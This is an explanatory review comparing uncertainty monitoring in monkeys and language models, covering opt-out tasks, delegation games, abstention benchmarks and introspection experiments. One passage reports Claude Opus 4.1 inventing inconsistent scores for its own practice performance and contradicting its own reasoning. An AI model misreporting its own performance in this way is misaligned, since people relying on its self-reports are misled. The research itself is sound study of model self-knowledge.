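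Commercial models also still make confident errors, as Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, acknowledged in 2025. Results in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* imply that Claude Sonnet 4.5 claimed to know 53% of the trivia answers it got wrong, GPT-5.2 77%, and Gemini 3 Flash 88%. Gemini got only 7% of the questions wrong, so it made few confident errors, but its claims to know were a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

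Newer models may be more selective about which questions they answer. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that the model had the lowest hallucination rate among those that correctly answered at least 45% of the factual questions set by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. Even if the 4.2% is a share of all questions, more than nine in ten of the answers it gave must have been right. It may have declined mainly questions it would have got wrong, or it may have declined many that it could have answered. To find out, testers would have to make it answer the questions it declined, as Hampton did with his macaques.

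## Language models given the option to decline

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on OpenAI's GPT-4o, using 1,000 four-option factual questions. When the model had to answer, it got 63.7% right. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option for declining. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of them and got 69.1% of the rest right, a chosen-forced advantage of 5.4 percentage points.

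The gain was small given how many questions GPT-4o declined. It gave 637 right answers when it had to answer and 300 when it could decline. If its answers to the questions it still took stayed the same, it had previously got about 60% of the declined questions right. It may have declined so many partly because of the prompt, which included instructions to be cautious and a false warning that some questions might have no correct option.

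The model's confidence did influence its choices. Confidence measured in the first round, before the model could decline, predicted declining much better than the question's general difficulty or topic did. GPT-4o declined about half the time when its confidence was 77%. But the model followed its confidence only loosely. On a separate set of questions, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. If confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, a model that declined the same number of questions strictly by confidence would have got about 94% of the rest right.

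Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence affects its decision to decline by altering the internal activity of Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters. They recorded this activity on 25 high-confidence trials and 25 low-confidence ones, and took the difference between the averages. Adding this difference while the model worked on new questions made it decline less often, and subtracting it made it decline more often. The rate of declining ranged from 7.0% with the largest addition to 66.5% with the largest subtraction.

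This is good evidence that the model's internal activity controls declining, but that activity may reflect more than confidence. The researchers sorted the trials by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded the probability of declining, so the difference between trials could include an inclination to decline regardless of confidence. The decline option also appeared beside the answers, as it did in the pigeon experiments where response competition was a possible explanation.

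### The Delegate Game

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted the animal opt-out test into a game with a simulated teammate. For each question, the model either answers or passes the question to the teammate, without having to state its confidence. Its goal is to get as many right answers as possible for the team. The prompt begins with 50 earlier questions that show how often the teammate was right. It also shows the model's own answers to those questions, but not whether they were correct.

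Suppose a model gets 90% of 50 easy questions right and 20% of 50 hard ones, for a total of 55 out of 100. A teammate gets half of each kind right. If the model answers every easy question and delegates every hard one, the team gets 45 + 25 = 70 right, 15 more than the model would alone.

A less selective model gains much less. If it delegates 70% of the hard questions and 30% of the easy ones, the team scores 59.5%. If it delegates half of the questions at random, the team scores 52.5%, which is lower than the model would score by answering everything itself.

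A model could reach the 70% score without self-knowledge by recognising hard questions from their length or subject. A model that knew exactly which of its answers were wrong would delegate those 45 questions and keep the other 55. The expected team score would then be 77.5%, if the teammate still got half of the delegated questions right.

Ackerman therefore used partial correlations, which measure how closely two variables are related after removing what other variables explain. He compared whether the model had answered a question correctly in an earlier test with whether it answered or delegated that question in the game. The variables he removed included subject, question length, the proportion of non-letter characters and, for the science questions, human ratings of difficulty. Where a model's token probabilities were available, he also had it estimate what share of college-educated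 people would get the question right, and removed that too.

He tested 17 models on science questions and obscure facts, each in multiple-choice and short-answer versions. Many of the correlations were statistically significant, but none exceeded 0.3, and few models succeeded on all four sets. Newer models generally did better. For comparison, the model in the example above that delegates 70% of hard questions and 30% of easy ones has a correlation of 0.28 between being wrong and delegating, and it gains the team only 4.5 points.

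Earlier correctness is a crude stand-in for confidence, since an unsure model can guess right and a confident one can be wrong. Ackerman also used entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability across the options:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

With four options, entropy is 0 if one has all the probability and 2 if all four are equally likely. A model that gives one option 70% and the others 10% each has an entropy of about 1.36. The partial correlation between entropy in the earlier test and delegation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. So models used their uncertainty better than the first measure suggests, but that uncertainty only moderately predicted which answers were right.

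Surface cues often influenced delegation at least as much as confidence did, and the models sometimes used them badly. Several models delegated factual questions more often when they asked for a number, although they did better than average on those questions. Nearly 30% of the cues that significantly predicted delegation shifted it in the wrong direction, as this one did.

Ackerman also asked models directly how confident they were, and their replies depended more on surface cues than their choices in the game did. In a version with no teammate, where models could pass or risk losing a point, passing was more closely related to how hard the question seemed for people in general. In another version, he had models decide whether to answer or delegate before producing an answer. Selected models still used their uncertainty, though less strongly, so response competition can't account for the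 whole effect, although it may have contributed in the main game.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose team scored higher on any question set than both the model and its teammate did alone. Its team beat the better of the two by 5.4 points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 points on the short-answer factual questions. In most cases, teams scored well below their better member, so the model would have done better by always answering or always delegating.

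*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* reports training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the delegation game, using only answer-or-delegate labels. The model's stated confidence then matched its uncertainty about answers more closely, although the training did not include stating confidence. This suggests that delegating and stating confidence draw on some of the same information.

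### Bias towards answering

OpenAI's models tended to answer when they should have delegated. Ackerman tested four of them on two question sets in two formats and found a significant bias towards answering in 15 of the 16 cases. GPT-5, which he ran without extended reasoning, had the strongest bias. Some models in the study were reluctant to delegate even when their teammate had got every practice question right.

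One of his measures of this response bias is

*a* × *t* − *d* × (1 − *t*),

where *t* is the teammate's accuracy, *a* is how often the model answers questions it got wrong before, and *d* is how often it delegates questions it got right. A positive result means the model delegates too little. Keeping a question it will get wrong counts for more when the teammate is good, and giving away one it would get right counts for more when the teammate is poor. Poor discrimination also affects this score, so Ackerman used a second measure based on answer probabilities where he could.

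A strong bias also lowers the correlations. If a model would get half of its questions right and delegates only 5% of all questions, the correlation between being wrong and delegating is only 0.23, even when it would have got every delegated question wrong. GPT-5's weak result may therefore be due more to its reluctance to delegate than to a poor sense of its own accuracy.

Claude Opus 4.1 also did poorly, probably for a different reason. When the prompt let it explain its choices, it sometimes invented a score for itself on the practice questions, giving 22% in one reply and 64% in another. It also contradicted its own reasoning about whether to delegate. Ackerman suggests it may have had a poor confidence signal or been unable to use one. Grok 3 had the opposite bias to OpenAI's models, and sometimes delegated a question while also writing the answer it would have given.

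*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measured response bias more directly by telling models how accurate a prediction was likely to be. The models predicted human decisions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, then either acted on the prediction or referred it to a person. The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would refer half of its cases. This threshold was about 53% for GPT-5-mini, so it acted on predictions little better than a coin toss, and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. In the Qwen3.5 family, the larger model was more cautious, with a threshold of 81% compared with 56% for the smaller one. Across the eight models, size did not predict the threshold.

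The right threshold depends on the penalties for a mistake and a referral, so neither extreme is wrong in itself. If the penalty for a mistake is four times the penalty for a referral, the model should refer cases with an accuracy below 75%. When told these penalties and given more reasoning effort, GPT-5-mini made the right choice 87.1% of the time, up from 64.7%. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 62.0% to 78.8% with both changes, but hardly at all with either one alone. Fine-tuning the Qwen model on worked calculations of the penalties made its choices almost perfect, as long as it was still told the accuracy. Response bias can therefore be corrected without improving self-knowledge.

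### Choosing a different answer

OpenAI's models did better in Ackerman's Second Chance Game, which tests whether a model can predict which answer it would give. Ackerman gives the model a question from the earlier test, tells it that its answer was wrong without showing that answer, and asks it to choose a different one. He compared how often the model changed its answer in this condition and when told only that its response had been lost.

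After allowing for the changes they made anyway, the best models changed their answers about half as often as perfect self-prediction would require. Guessing, picking implausible options or becoming more erratic could not explain the results of GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini or GPT-4.1 on either multiple-choice set, although each can change a model's answer. When these models changed their answer, they usually chose the option they had ranked second. Knowing which answer one would give may therefore be a separate skill from knowing whether to trust it.

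### A discrimination task for artificial agents

Voudouris, Voudouris and Cheke (2025), in *Using Tools From Animal Psychology to Measure Metacognition in Artificial Intelligence*, stayed closer to the original animal experiments. They tested vision-language models, which take both images and text, and reinforcement learning agents on telling apart two stimuli whose similarity varied. The systems were rewarded for a correct choice and punished for an error, but they could also decline to choose.

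The researchers measured whether the systems declined more often when the stimuli were more similar, and found limited evidence that they monitored their uncertainty. As in the sparse-dense task, an agent could simply have learned to avoid the pairs that bring punishment. This is a practical concern with reinforcement learning agents because they learn from rewards. If such an agent declined hard pairs as selectively as a macaque, that would support Le Pelley's argument that reward learning can produce this behaviour. The limited result provides little support for that argument, but an agent can also fail because it had too little training or the punishment was too mild.

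### MIRROR

A model might be good at one kind of test and bad at another, as Ackerman's two games suggest. In *MIRROR*, Wang (2026) gave 16 models the same questions in several forms. The models could bet on an answer, skip the question, choose between an easier and a harder question, or use a tool. Wang also looked for hedging in their ordinary answers. In the skipping test, a right answer earned three points, an error lost one, and skipping earned one, so a model should skip when its chance of being right is below 50%.

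If all five tests measured one sense of uncertainty, they should identify the same questions as hard for a model. Among eight models with enough data, the average correlation between tests ranged from −0.06 to 0.36. For the Llama 3.1 models, it was −0.03 with 8 billion parameters, 0.01 with 70 billion and 0.11 with 405 billion. The correlation rose only slightly with size, and a model's willingness to skip a question is still a poor predictor of how it will bet.

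Wang's own scaling analysis uses the same three models but a different measure, the "MIRROR gap". He reports that accuracy rose with size while the gap did not shrink, and concludes that scale does not solve the problem. But the gap is the difference between a model's accuracy when it has to bet and when it answers freely, regardless of the size of its bets. A model could have a large gap because it does better in one format, even if its bets separated its right and wrong answers perfectly. The main results also fit the conclusion poorly. In them, the three models' accuracy was 39%, 41% and 39%, and their gaps were 19, 21 and 10 points, so the largest model was hardly more accurate but had the smallest gap.

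The most informative part of MIRROR tests whether models act on their self-knowledge. Wang first compared each model's accuracy in eight areas, such as arithmetic and spatial reasoning, to find its weak ones. The model then worked on two-part tasks and could attempt each part, use a tool or hand the part over. Wang counted how often the model attempted a part in a weak area and got it wrong.

| Condition | Parts in weak areas attempted and failed |
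|---|---|
| No information about its abilities | 60.0% |
| Shown its own scores | 60.5% |
| Shown its scores and told to act on them | 51.4% |
| A separate program enforces the scores | 14.3% |

Showing models their scores made no difference, so not knowing their weak areas was probably not the main reason they kept attempting these tasks. Telling them to use the scores helped somewhat. Wang concludes that models fail to act on their partial self-knowledge and outside control works better.

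The large drop in the last row is not much evidence about the models, though, because the program took weak-area tasks away from them, and a task they did not attempt could not count as a failure. The share of parts they handled themselves fell from about 90% to 46%, and 39% of the handovers were unnecessary because the models could have done the work. Connection failures also left 28% of the results missing, and counting those as errors reduces the improvement from 73% to 56%.

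It is also unclear whether the models had a reason to decline. If wrong attempts carry no penalty, as on most benchmarks, a model loses nothing by trying. The 20 people in Wang's pilot had no such failures, but they got almost everything right in the first test and so had little need to decline.

### Models released in 2026

Recent models do much better on at least one test that penalises guessing. AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions from Artificial Analysis, awards a point for a right answer, deducts one for an error and gives nothing for declining. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported in November that even the best models scored only slightly above zero, so they were right barely more often than wrong. A later *AA-Omniscience* ranking gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 33 points and GPT-5.5 20. Artificial Analysis now ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first, with 54.

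Some of this progress comes from knowing more. The scores and accuracy figures together show how often two of the models declined:

| Model | Score | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | 22% | 10% |

GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in its ranking but placed behind Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 overall because it got so many questions wrong. No model in Gemini 4 Carbon's ranking got more than 68% right, so with a score of 54, Gemini 4 Carbon must have gotten at most 14% wrong and declined at least 18%, more than either model in the table.

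Models also differ in how readily they withdraw answers they have already given. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) asked 20 models after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it. Claude Sonnet 4.6's withdrawal rate was 39 percentage points higher for wrong answers than for right ones, and GPT-5.4's was 28 points higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept about 97% of its answers whether they were right or wrong. DeepSeek R1, an older reasoning model, withdrew more than 90% of its answers, although nearly all of them were right.

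In another task, models could answer directly for full credit, take a hint for half credit or decline for a quarter. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 answered directly 98.6% of the time, and Cacioli concludes that they monitor their answers without regulating their behaviour beforehand. But Sonnet earned 91% of the available credit, so it must have got more than nine in ten questions right. Even if a hint guaranteed the right answer, taking one would raise the expected score only when the chance of answering correctly without it was below 50%. Sonnet would have gained less than five percentage points by taking hints on exactly the questions it got wrong.

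In Cacioli's results, the trend with model size differs between families. On questions about calibration, the gap between the withdrawal rates for wrong and right answers rose from 17 to 28 percentage points across three sizes of GPT-5.4, fell from 30 to 11 across three Qwen models, and stayed around 17 or 18 in the Gemma family. Each model was given only 90 of these questions. If a model got 15 wrong, its withdrawal rate for wrong answers would have a standard error of up to 13 percentage points, so chance could produce trends like these.

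*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used much clearer incentives. Seven open models with up to 32 billion parameters could answer a multiple-choice question themselves or give up points to use an expert's answer. A right answer from either source earned one point, and a wrong answer earned nothing. With an expert who is right 80% of the time and a deduction of 0.2 points for asking, asking earns 0.6 points on average, so a model should ask only when its own chance of being right is below 60%.

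All seven models asked more often when they were less confident. When asking carried no waiting cost, they asked on 38–98% of the questions where they were least confident and 0–52% of those where they were most confident. But how often they asked depended little on what help was worth. Raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased asking by at least 42 percentage points when help was free, but the largest increase was under 6. The models still asked 21–94% of the time when asking cost 1.5 points or more, even though a right answer from the expert was then worth less than a wrong answer of their own.

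Some newer and larger models also made this mistake. You et al. also tested 46 models, including GPT-6 Sol, and 16 of them clearly asked more than half the time at this cost. In the seven-model experiment, adding a small charge for help made four models ask for it more often. Just mentioning that the expert would reply after zero seconds increased asking in five models, by up to 23 points, so part of the effect may come from drawing attention to the option.

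The researchers then used a simple rule to choose between the model's answer and the expert's on trivia questions, based on the model's confidence and the stated point penalties. This earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices. A rule that used each model's average accuracy instead of its confidence did at least as well, so on these questions, confidence in individual answers added nothing to a good estimate of the model's overall ability. The models lost points mainly by misjudging when help was worth the points it took.

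## Whether species differences and scale trends are comparable

Macaques usually decline hard trials more selectively than capuchins, and larger language models often judge their own answers better than smaller ones. Comparing capuchins to small models and macaques to large ones would be informative only if the two differences had similar causes, and neither difference has a single known cause.

### What varies between species and between models

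Capuchins and macaques differ in ancestry, but also in what motivates them and how researchers have trained them. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* notes that animals typically need many hundreds of trials before they use an opt-out response strategically, so researchers have tested apes with other tasks. According to Subias and colleagues, most ape studies use tubes and little training, while most macaque studies use computers and extensive training. They rate the evidence for both bonobos and capuchins as "moderate", but the bonobo rating is based on tube tests alone, while the capuchin rating is based on mixed results from several kinds of test.

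Results can also depend on which sense a task relies on. Taylor and others gave the tubes task to three species of lemur and found no sign of metacognition. Subias and colleagues caution that the lemurs may not have understood transparent tubes, and suggest testing them with smells or sounds.

Risk tolerance is a common explanation for the capuchins' reluctance to decline, but it is hard to treat as a fixed trait of a species. *Sex and Age Differences in Decision-Making Under Risk* reviews earlier comparisons that classed both rhesus macaques and capuchins as risk-prone, and later work that found both can be risk-seeking or risk-averse, depending on the task. Researchers would need to measure risk tolerance in the same task before using it to explain the difference in declining.

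Models differ in size, training text and post-training. Lindsey (2026) compared nine Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* and lists the many uncontrolled differences between them as a limitation. He also tested versions that shared a base model but had different post-training, and their results sometimes differed considerably. Animal researchers have no equivalent, because they cannot raise the same animal in two different ways.

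Parameter count is also a poor analogue for brain size, because larger models usually know more as well. Macaques and capuchins differ in experience and in other ways besides brain size. The analysis of birds, rats and bees found no link between brain size and uncertainty monitoring, but with only four species it was very unlikely to detect one.

Developers can change a model's size while holding its training text fixed, so a scale trend can in principle come from a controlled experiment, which is impossible for a species difference. But developers usually train only one model at each size. Even if size made no difference, the scores of three models would rise in order of size one time in six. Species comparisons test several animals from each species but are limited by covering very few species.

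The two fields also set task difficulty differently. In one version of the sparse-dense task, the experimenters kept the difficulty near each subject's threshold so that better eyesight would not be mistaken for better monitoring. Most studies of scale use the same questions for every model, so higher accuracy alone can improve some measures of self-knowledge.

### Reluctance and insensitivity

A capuchin that rarely declines trials and a model that rarely delegates may both have a usable signal of uncertainty. The table below shows four hypothetical subjects, each given equal numbers of easy and hard trials. Sensitivity (*d*′) is calculated from the rates at which each subject declines easy and hard trials.

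| Subject | Declines easy trials | Declines hard trials | Sensitivity (*d*′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing and sensitive | 10% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Reluctant and sensitive | 0.1% | 6% | 1.5 |
| Willing and insensitive | 35% | 35% | 0 |
| Reluctant and insensitive | 3% | 3% | 0 |

The first two subjects distinguish hard trials from easy ones equally well, but the second needs to be much less certain before it declines. In a test with 50 easy and 50 hard trials, both reluctant subjects would decline about three times. Nearly all of the sensitive one's declines would be on hard trials. But if the insensitive one declined three times, there would be a one in eight chance that all three were on hard trials, so an experimenter who saw this pattern could not tell which subject it was. Five declines, all on hard trials, would be more convincing, since the chance of that pattern would be only one in 32.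 The reluctant but sensitive subject would need about 83 hard trials on average to decline five times. A subject that never declines could have any level of sensitivity.

Most of the capuchins in the 2009 density experiments could fit either of the reluctant rows. Capuchins declined less often than macaques in *What are my chances?*, but that does not show how sensitive they were either. Some of Perdue and colleagues' capuchins declined trials with no clear relation to difficulty. They resemble the willing but insensitive subject and are better evidence of a real limitation.

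Researchers can sometimes settle the matter for a model from its answer probabilities. In Ackerman's study, these probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.5 and 0.75, depending on the model, so some models had a moderately useful signal and others had almost none. But the probabilities were not available for GPT-5, the model most reluctant to delegate, so its reluctance is about as hard to interpret as a capuchin's.

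A fairer comparison would adjust the rewards until every subject declined about 30% of trials, then check which trials each one declined. Changing the prompt might be enough for a model, but a capuchin might need weeks of retraining, which could also change its sensitivity.

### Private uncertainty and shared difficulty

A subject can also decline the right trials because it has learned which ones are hard for everyone. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested whether models know anything more specific about themselves. They ran 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on six benchmarks of 421 to 1,000 questions each. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, academic subjects, law, mathematics (two benchmarks) and scientific programming.

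Before the model attempted a question, the researchers asked it to predict, yes or no, whether it could answer without extra context, such as the encyclopedia passage the question was based on. On every benchmark except law, they also asked it to suppose that it had answered correctly with the context, and to judge whether it could have done so without it.

They then compared the models' replies using tetrachoric correlation, which separates response bias from the underlying judgment of difficulty. It assumes that a model says yes when its hidden level of confidence exceeds its own threshold. The method can therefore detect that two models rank the questions identically even when one says yes to 80% of them and the other to 30%.

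A single shared scale of difficulty accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence on general knowledge questions, and the models differed mainly in their thresholds. The academic and legal questions also produced a strong shared scale, along with a few smaller patterns. The method fitted the mathematics and programming results poorly, so Moran and Whiting treat that part of the analysis as exploratory.

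Next, they compared every pair of models to see whether the one that was more confident about a question also did better on it. Their measure runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. It averaged 0.037 on general knowledge, and 0.025 and 0.072 on the two sets of mathematics problems.

Even these small figures overstate the models' self-knowledge, because pairs with very different accuracy can score well without it. Suppose one model fails every question and always predicts that it will. The other model is then more confident whenever it predicts success, and does better whenever it answers correctly. The pair's score therefore depends only on how well the second model predicts its own success, which it could do from shared difficulty alone. When Moran and Whiting kept only pairs with similar accuracy, the relation disappeared on every benchmark except one of the mathematics sets.

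On that set, differences in confidence were related to differences in performance mainly in pairs where one model had been trained to reason and the other had not. The reasoning models often solved the problem while deciding whether they could solve it. Moran and Whiting do not count this as metacognition, which they define as judging an ability without using it. A broader definition of uncertainty monitoring would include it if the model then used the result to decide what to do. But between two reasoning models, the relation was again not significant.

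One model's confidence can predict another model's success just as well as it predicts its own. For example, suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. Two models each correctly answer 90% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones, and their successes are otherwise unrelated. Each says "yes, I can answer" to 80% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones, at random within each group.

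| | Model A is right | Model B is right |
|---|---|---|
| When A says yes | 78% | 78% |
| When A says no | 42% | 42% |

A is right much more often when it answers yes than when it answers no, so its confidence helps predict whether it is right. It predicts equally well whether B is right. When A answers yes and B answers no, each has a 60% chance of being right, so their disagreement doesn't help us decide which to trust.

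Moran and Whiting found something similar when they asked representative models the same confidence question 20 times. The average prediction of all the models was generally at least as good as each model's own repeated judgments. For GPT-4o on mathematics, the AUROC was 0.742 using the group's average and 0.630 using GPT-4o's own judgments. Some of the group's advantage may come from averaging, because mistakes tend to vary more between models than between repeated samples from one model.

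The models' yes-or-no replies also left out information. On the legal questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash's own judgments had an AUROC of 0.474, slightly worse than chance. A simple program reached 0.788 using features of the question and of the model's reasoning before its reply, such as its length and words like "maybe" and "wait". The researchers had trained the program on which answers were right, an advantage the model did not have. Still, an uninformative reply does not prove that the model lacked a signal. The single yes or no in the main analysis could also hide small differences between models, because 60% and 90% confidence may both produce a yes.

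### Signals inside the model

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for private knowledge in the internal activity of three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, rather than in their replies. They recorded each model's activity while it read a question and trained a simple classifier to predict from that activity whether the model would answer correctly. They then tried to make the same prediction from another model's activity.

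Across all questions, a model's own activity gave no consistent advantage in predicting whether it would answer correctly. But both models were right or both were wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems, so a classifier could do well by detecting which questions were easy for both. On the questions that only one of the two models got right, a model's own activity predicted its success about 5% better for factual questions, but no better for mathematics.

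The 5% may overstate a model's self-knowledge. A classifier that uses another model's activity may pick up signs of that model's success, which are misleading on exactly these questions. But such signs would have to be specific to one model, so the result still suggests that some private information exists. It is also consistent with the small differences that Kadavath and colleagues found between two models trained on different text.

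A better observer can overcome this private advantage. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model was better than a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at predicting whether the Llama model's answers were correct. Scale could therefore improve self-evaluation by making a model a better judge of questions and answers in general. Macaques are not expected to be better than capuchins at judging another monkey's memory, so the species tests leave out much of what a scale trend may reflect.

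*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) extended the question to whether models can predict their own behaviour, such as giving in to pushback. It compared 12 models' predictions with what they did in nine evaluations. When models saw the exact test items, their predictions about themselves correlated with their behaviour at 0.24 on average. Their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did about as well, at 0.28. On the four evaluations suitable for comparing sizes, the correlation for the most advanced models' self-reports was only 0.02 higher than for smaller models'. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement remains possible.

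Their results also show why self-knowledge is difficult to detect in tests of ability. Only about 4% of the reliable variation in which academic subjects were hard for a model was specific to that model. Even a perfectly self-aware model could therefore have reported little about its difficulties that a well-informed observer couldn't.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

Models do have an advantage in predicting themselves when they behave less alike. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) asked models about hypothetical responses, such as what the second character of their next text would be, without letting them write that text first. The researchers fine-tuned each model on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They then trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour, and tested both on new tasks.

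| Model whose behaviour was predicted | Its own accuracy | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so greater general ability cannot explain both results. More examples did not close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, without any new questions about itself. Its predictions afterwards matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

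Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its answer internally and then reports the property it was asked about. Given "Near the summits of Mount", it might internally produce "Fuji" and report its second letter, "u". This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of long responses, such as the sentiment of a film review, since long responses would be harder to simulate. The models also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they themselves would change an answer when challenged. Llama predicted this for itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it for Llama with 76.5%.

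These findings are compatible with Moran and Whiting's. A model can predict its answer by running part of the process that produces it. But whether the answer is true also depends on facts outside the model, so a model that has learned a misconception could predict its own wrong answer perfectly while assigning near-certain confidence to it.

The advantage might not require introspection even for predicting behaviour. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that inherent differences between two models could let one predict its own outputs better. Lindsey explains this objection in terms of similarity, since models predict similar models better and every model is most similar to itself. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers predicted their behaviour better than explanations from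 other models that had given the same answer. Similarity could contribute to that result too.

Lindsey distinguishes self-modelling (knowledge of how one would behave) from introspection (access to one's current internal states). A model might judge whether it knows a person with a mechanism that recognises familiar names. In one case Lindsey describes, this mechanism appeared to work separately from those that retrieve facts about the person. It could determine when the model declines to answer without any check on whether the particular fact was available.

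To test for introspection, Lindsey inserted patterns representing concepts into models' internal activity and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, did best, but among the others performance did not follow capability closely. No base model he tested detected injections more often than it raised false alarms. Greater capability may help a model detect injected thoughts, but this ability also depends on post-training and may have little to do with knowing whether an answer is right.

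### What each field could test in the other

Lindsey's injections resemble Hampton's trials without a sample in animal research. Both change an internal state and test whether the response changes with it. Subias and colleagues describe a monkey that still used the escape response appropriately when magnetic stimulation disrupted its memory, which makes external cues an unlikely explanation.

The animal work suggests several experiments on models, though the predictions below are inferences that none of these studies tested. If declining to answer takes more working memory than answering, as it seemed to in macaques, adding a second task should make a model decline less selectively before it makes the model's answers worse. The comparison is imperfect because the prompt stays available to a model, while the picture shown to a monkey disappears. Limiting how much the model may write before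 answering might be a closer match. If neither change affected the model, that would not show that monkeys can monitor uncertainty without working memory.

Prefrontal impairments in macaques affected their judgments about their memory but not the memory itself, which suggests a sharper test for language models. If a model detects familiarity separately from retrieving facts, disabling that detection should make it less accurate at choosing which questions to decline, without changing its answers when it must respond.

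Misleading cues could also be used to compare animals and models. Ferrigno and others found that the contrast of the images changed macaques' confidence without changing their accuracy. Researchers could similarly make a question look more familiar to a model without adding information about the answer. If the model then declined to answer less often but was no more accurate when forced to answer, it would be relying on an indirect cue, as the macaques did. The mechanisms could still differ despite this similarity in behaviour.

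Moran and Whiting's comparison of pairs could also be useful for animals. Two monkeys could see the same displays in the same order, with some trials that neither could decline. If one monkey's declining predicted the other's errors as well as it predicted its own, both might be responding to shared difficulty. But the macaque with an unusual boundary between "sparse" and "dense" declined most often near that boundary instead of the correct one, which suggests that declining can reflect something more individual. A memory test might show this more clearly, because two monkeys will often forget different samples even when they see the same ones.

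Practice in self-reporting removed most of the difference between small and large Qwen2.5 models, so a difference in performance before training need not reflect a fixed limit. Capuchins might also catch up with macaques after training that rewarded them for declining selectively across several tasks. But the Qwen result does not show that this is likely, because capuchins learn differently and may lack a signal that the small models already had.

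Model results are even weaker evidence about how uncertainty monitoring evolved. They show that a system without a primate brain can selectively decline to answer, but language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including many examples of people admitting what they do not know. A capuchin, by contrast, has to learn what the uncertainty response is for from its consequences.
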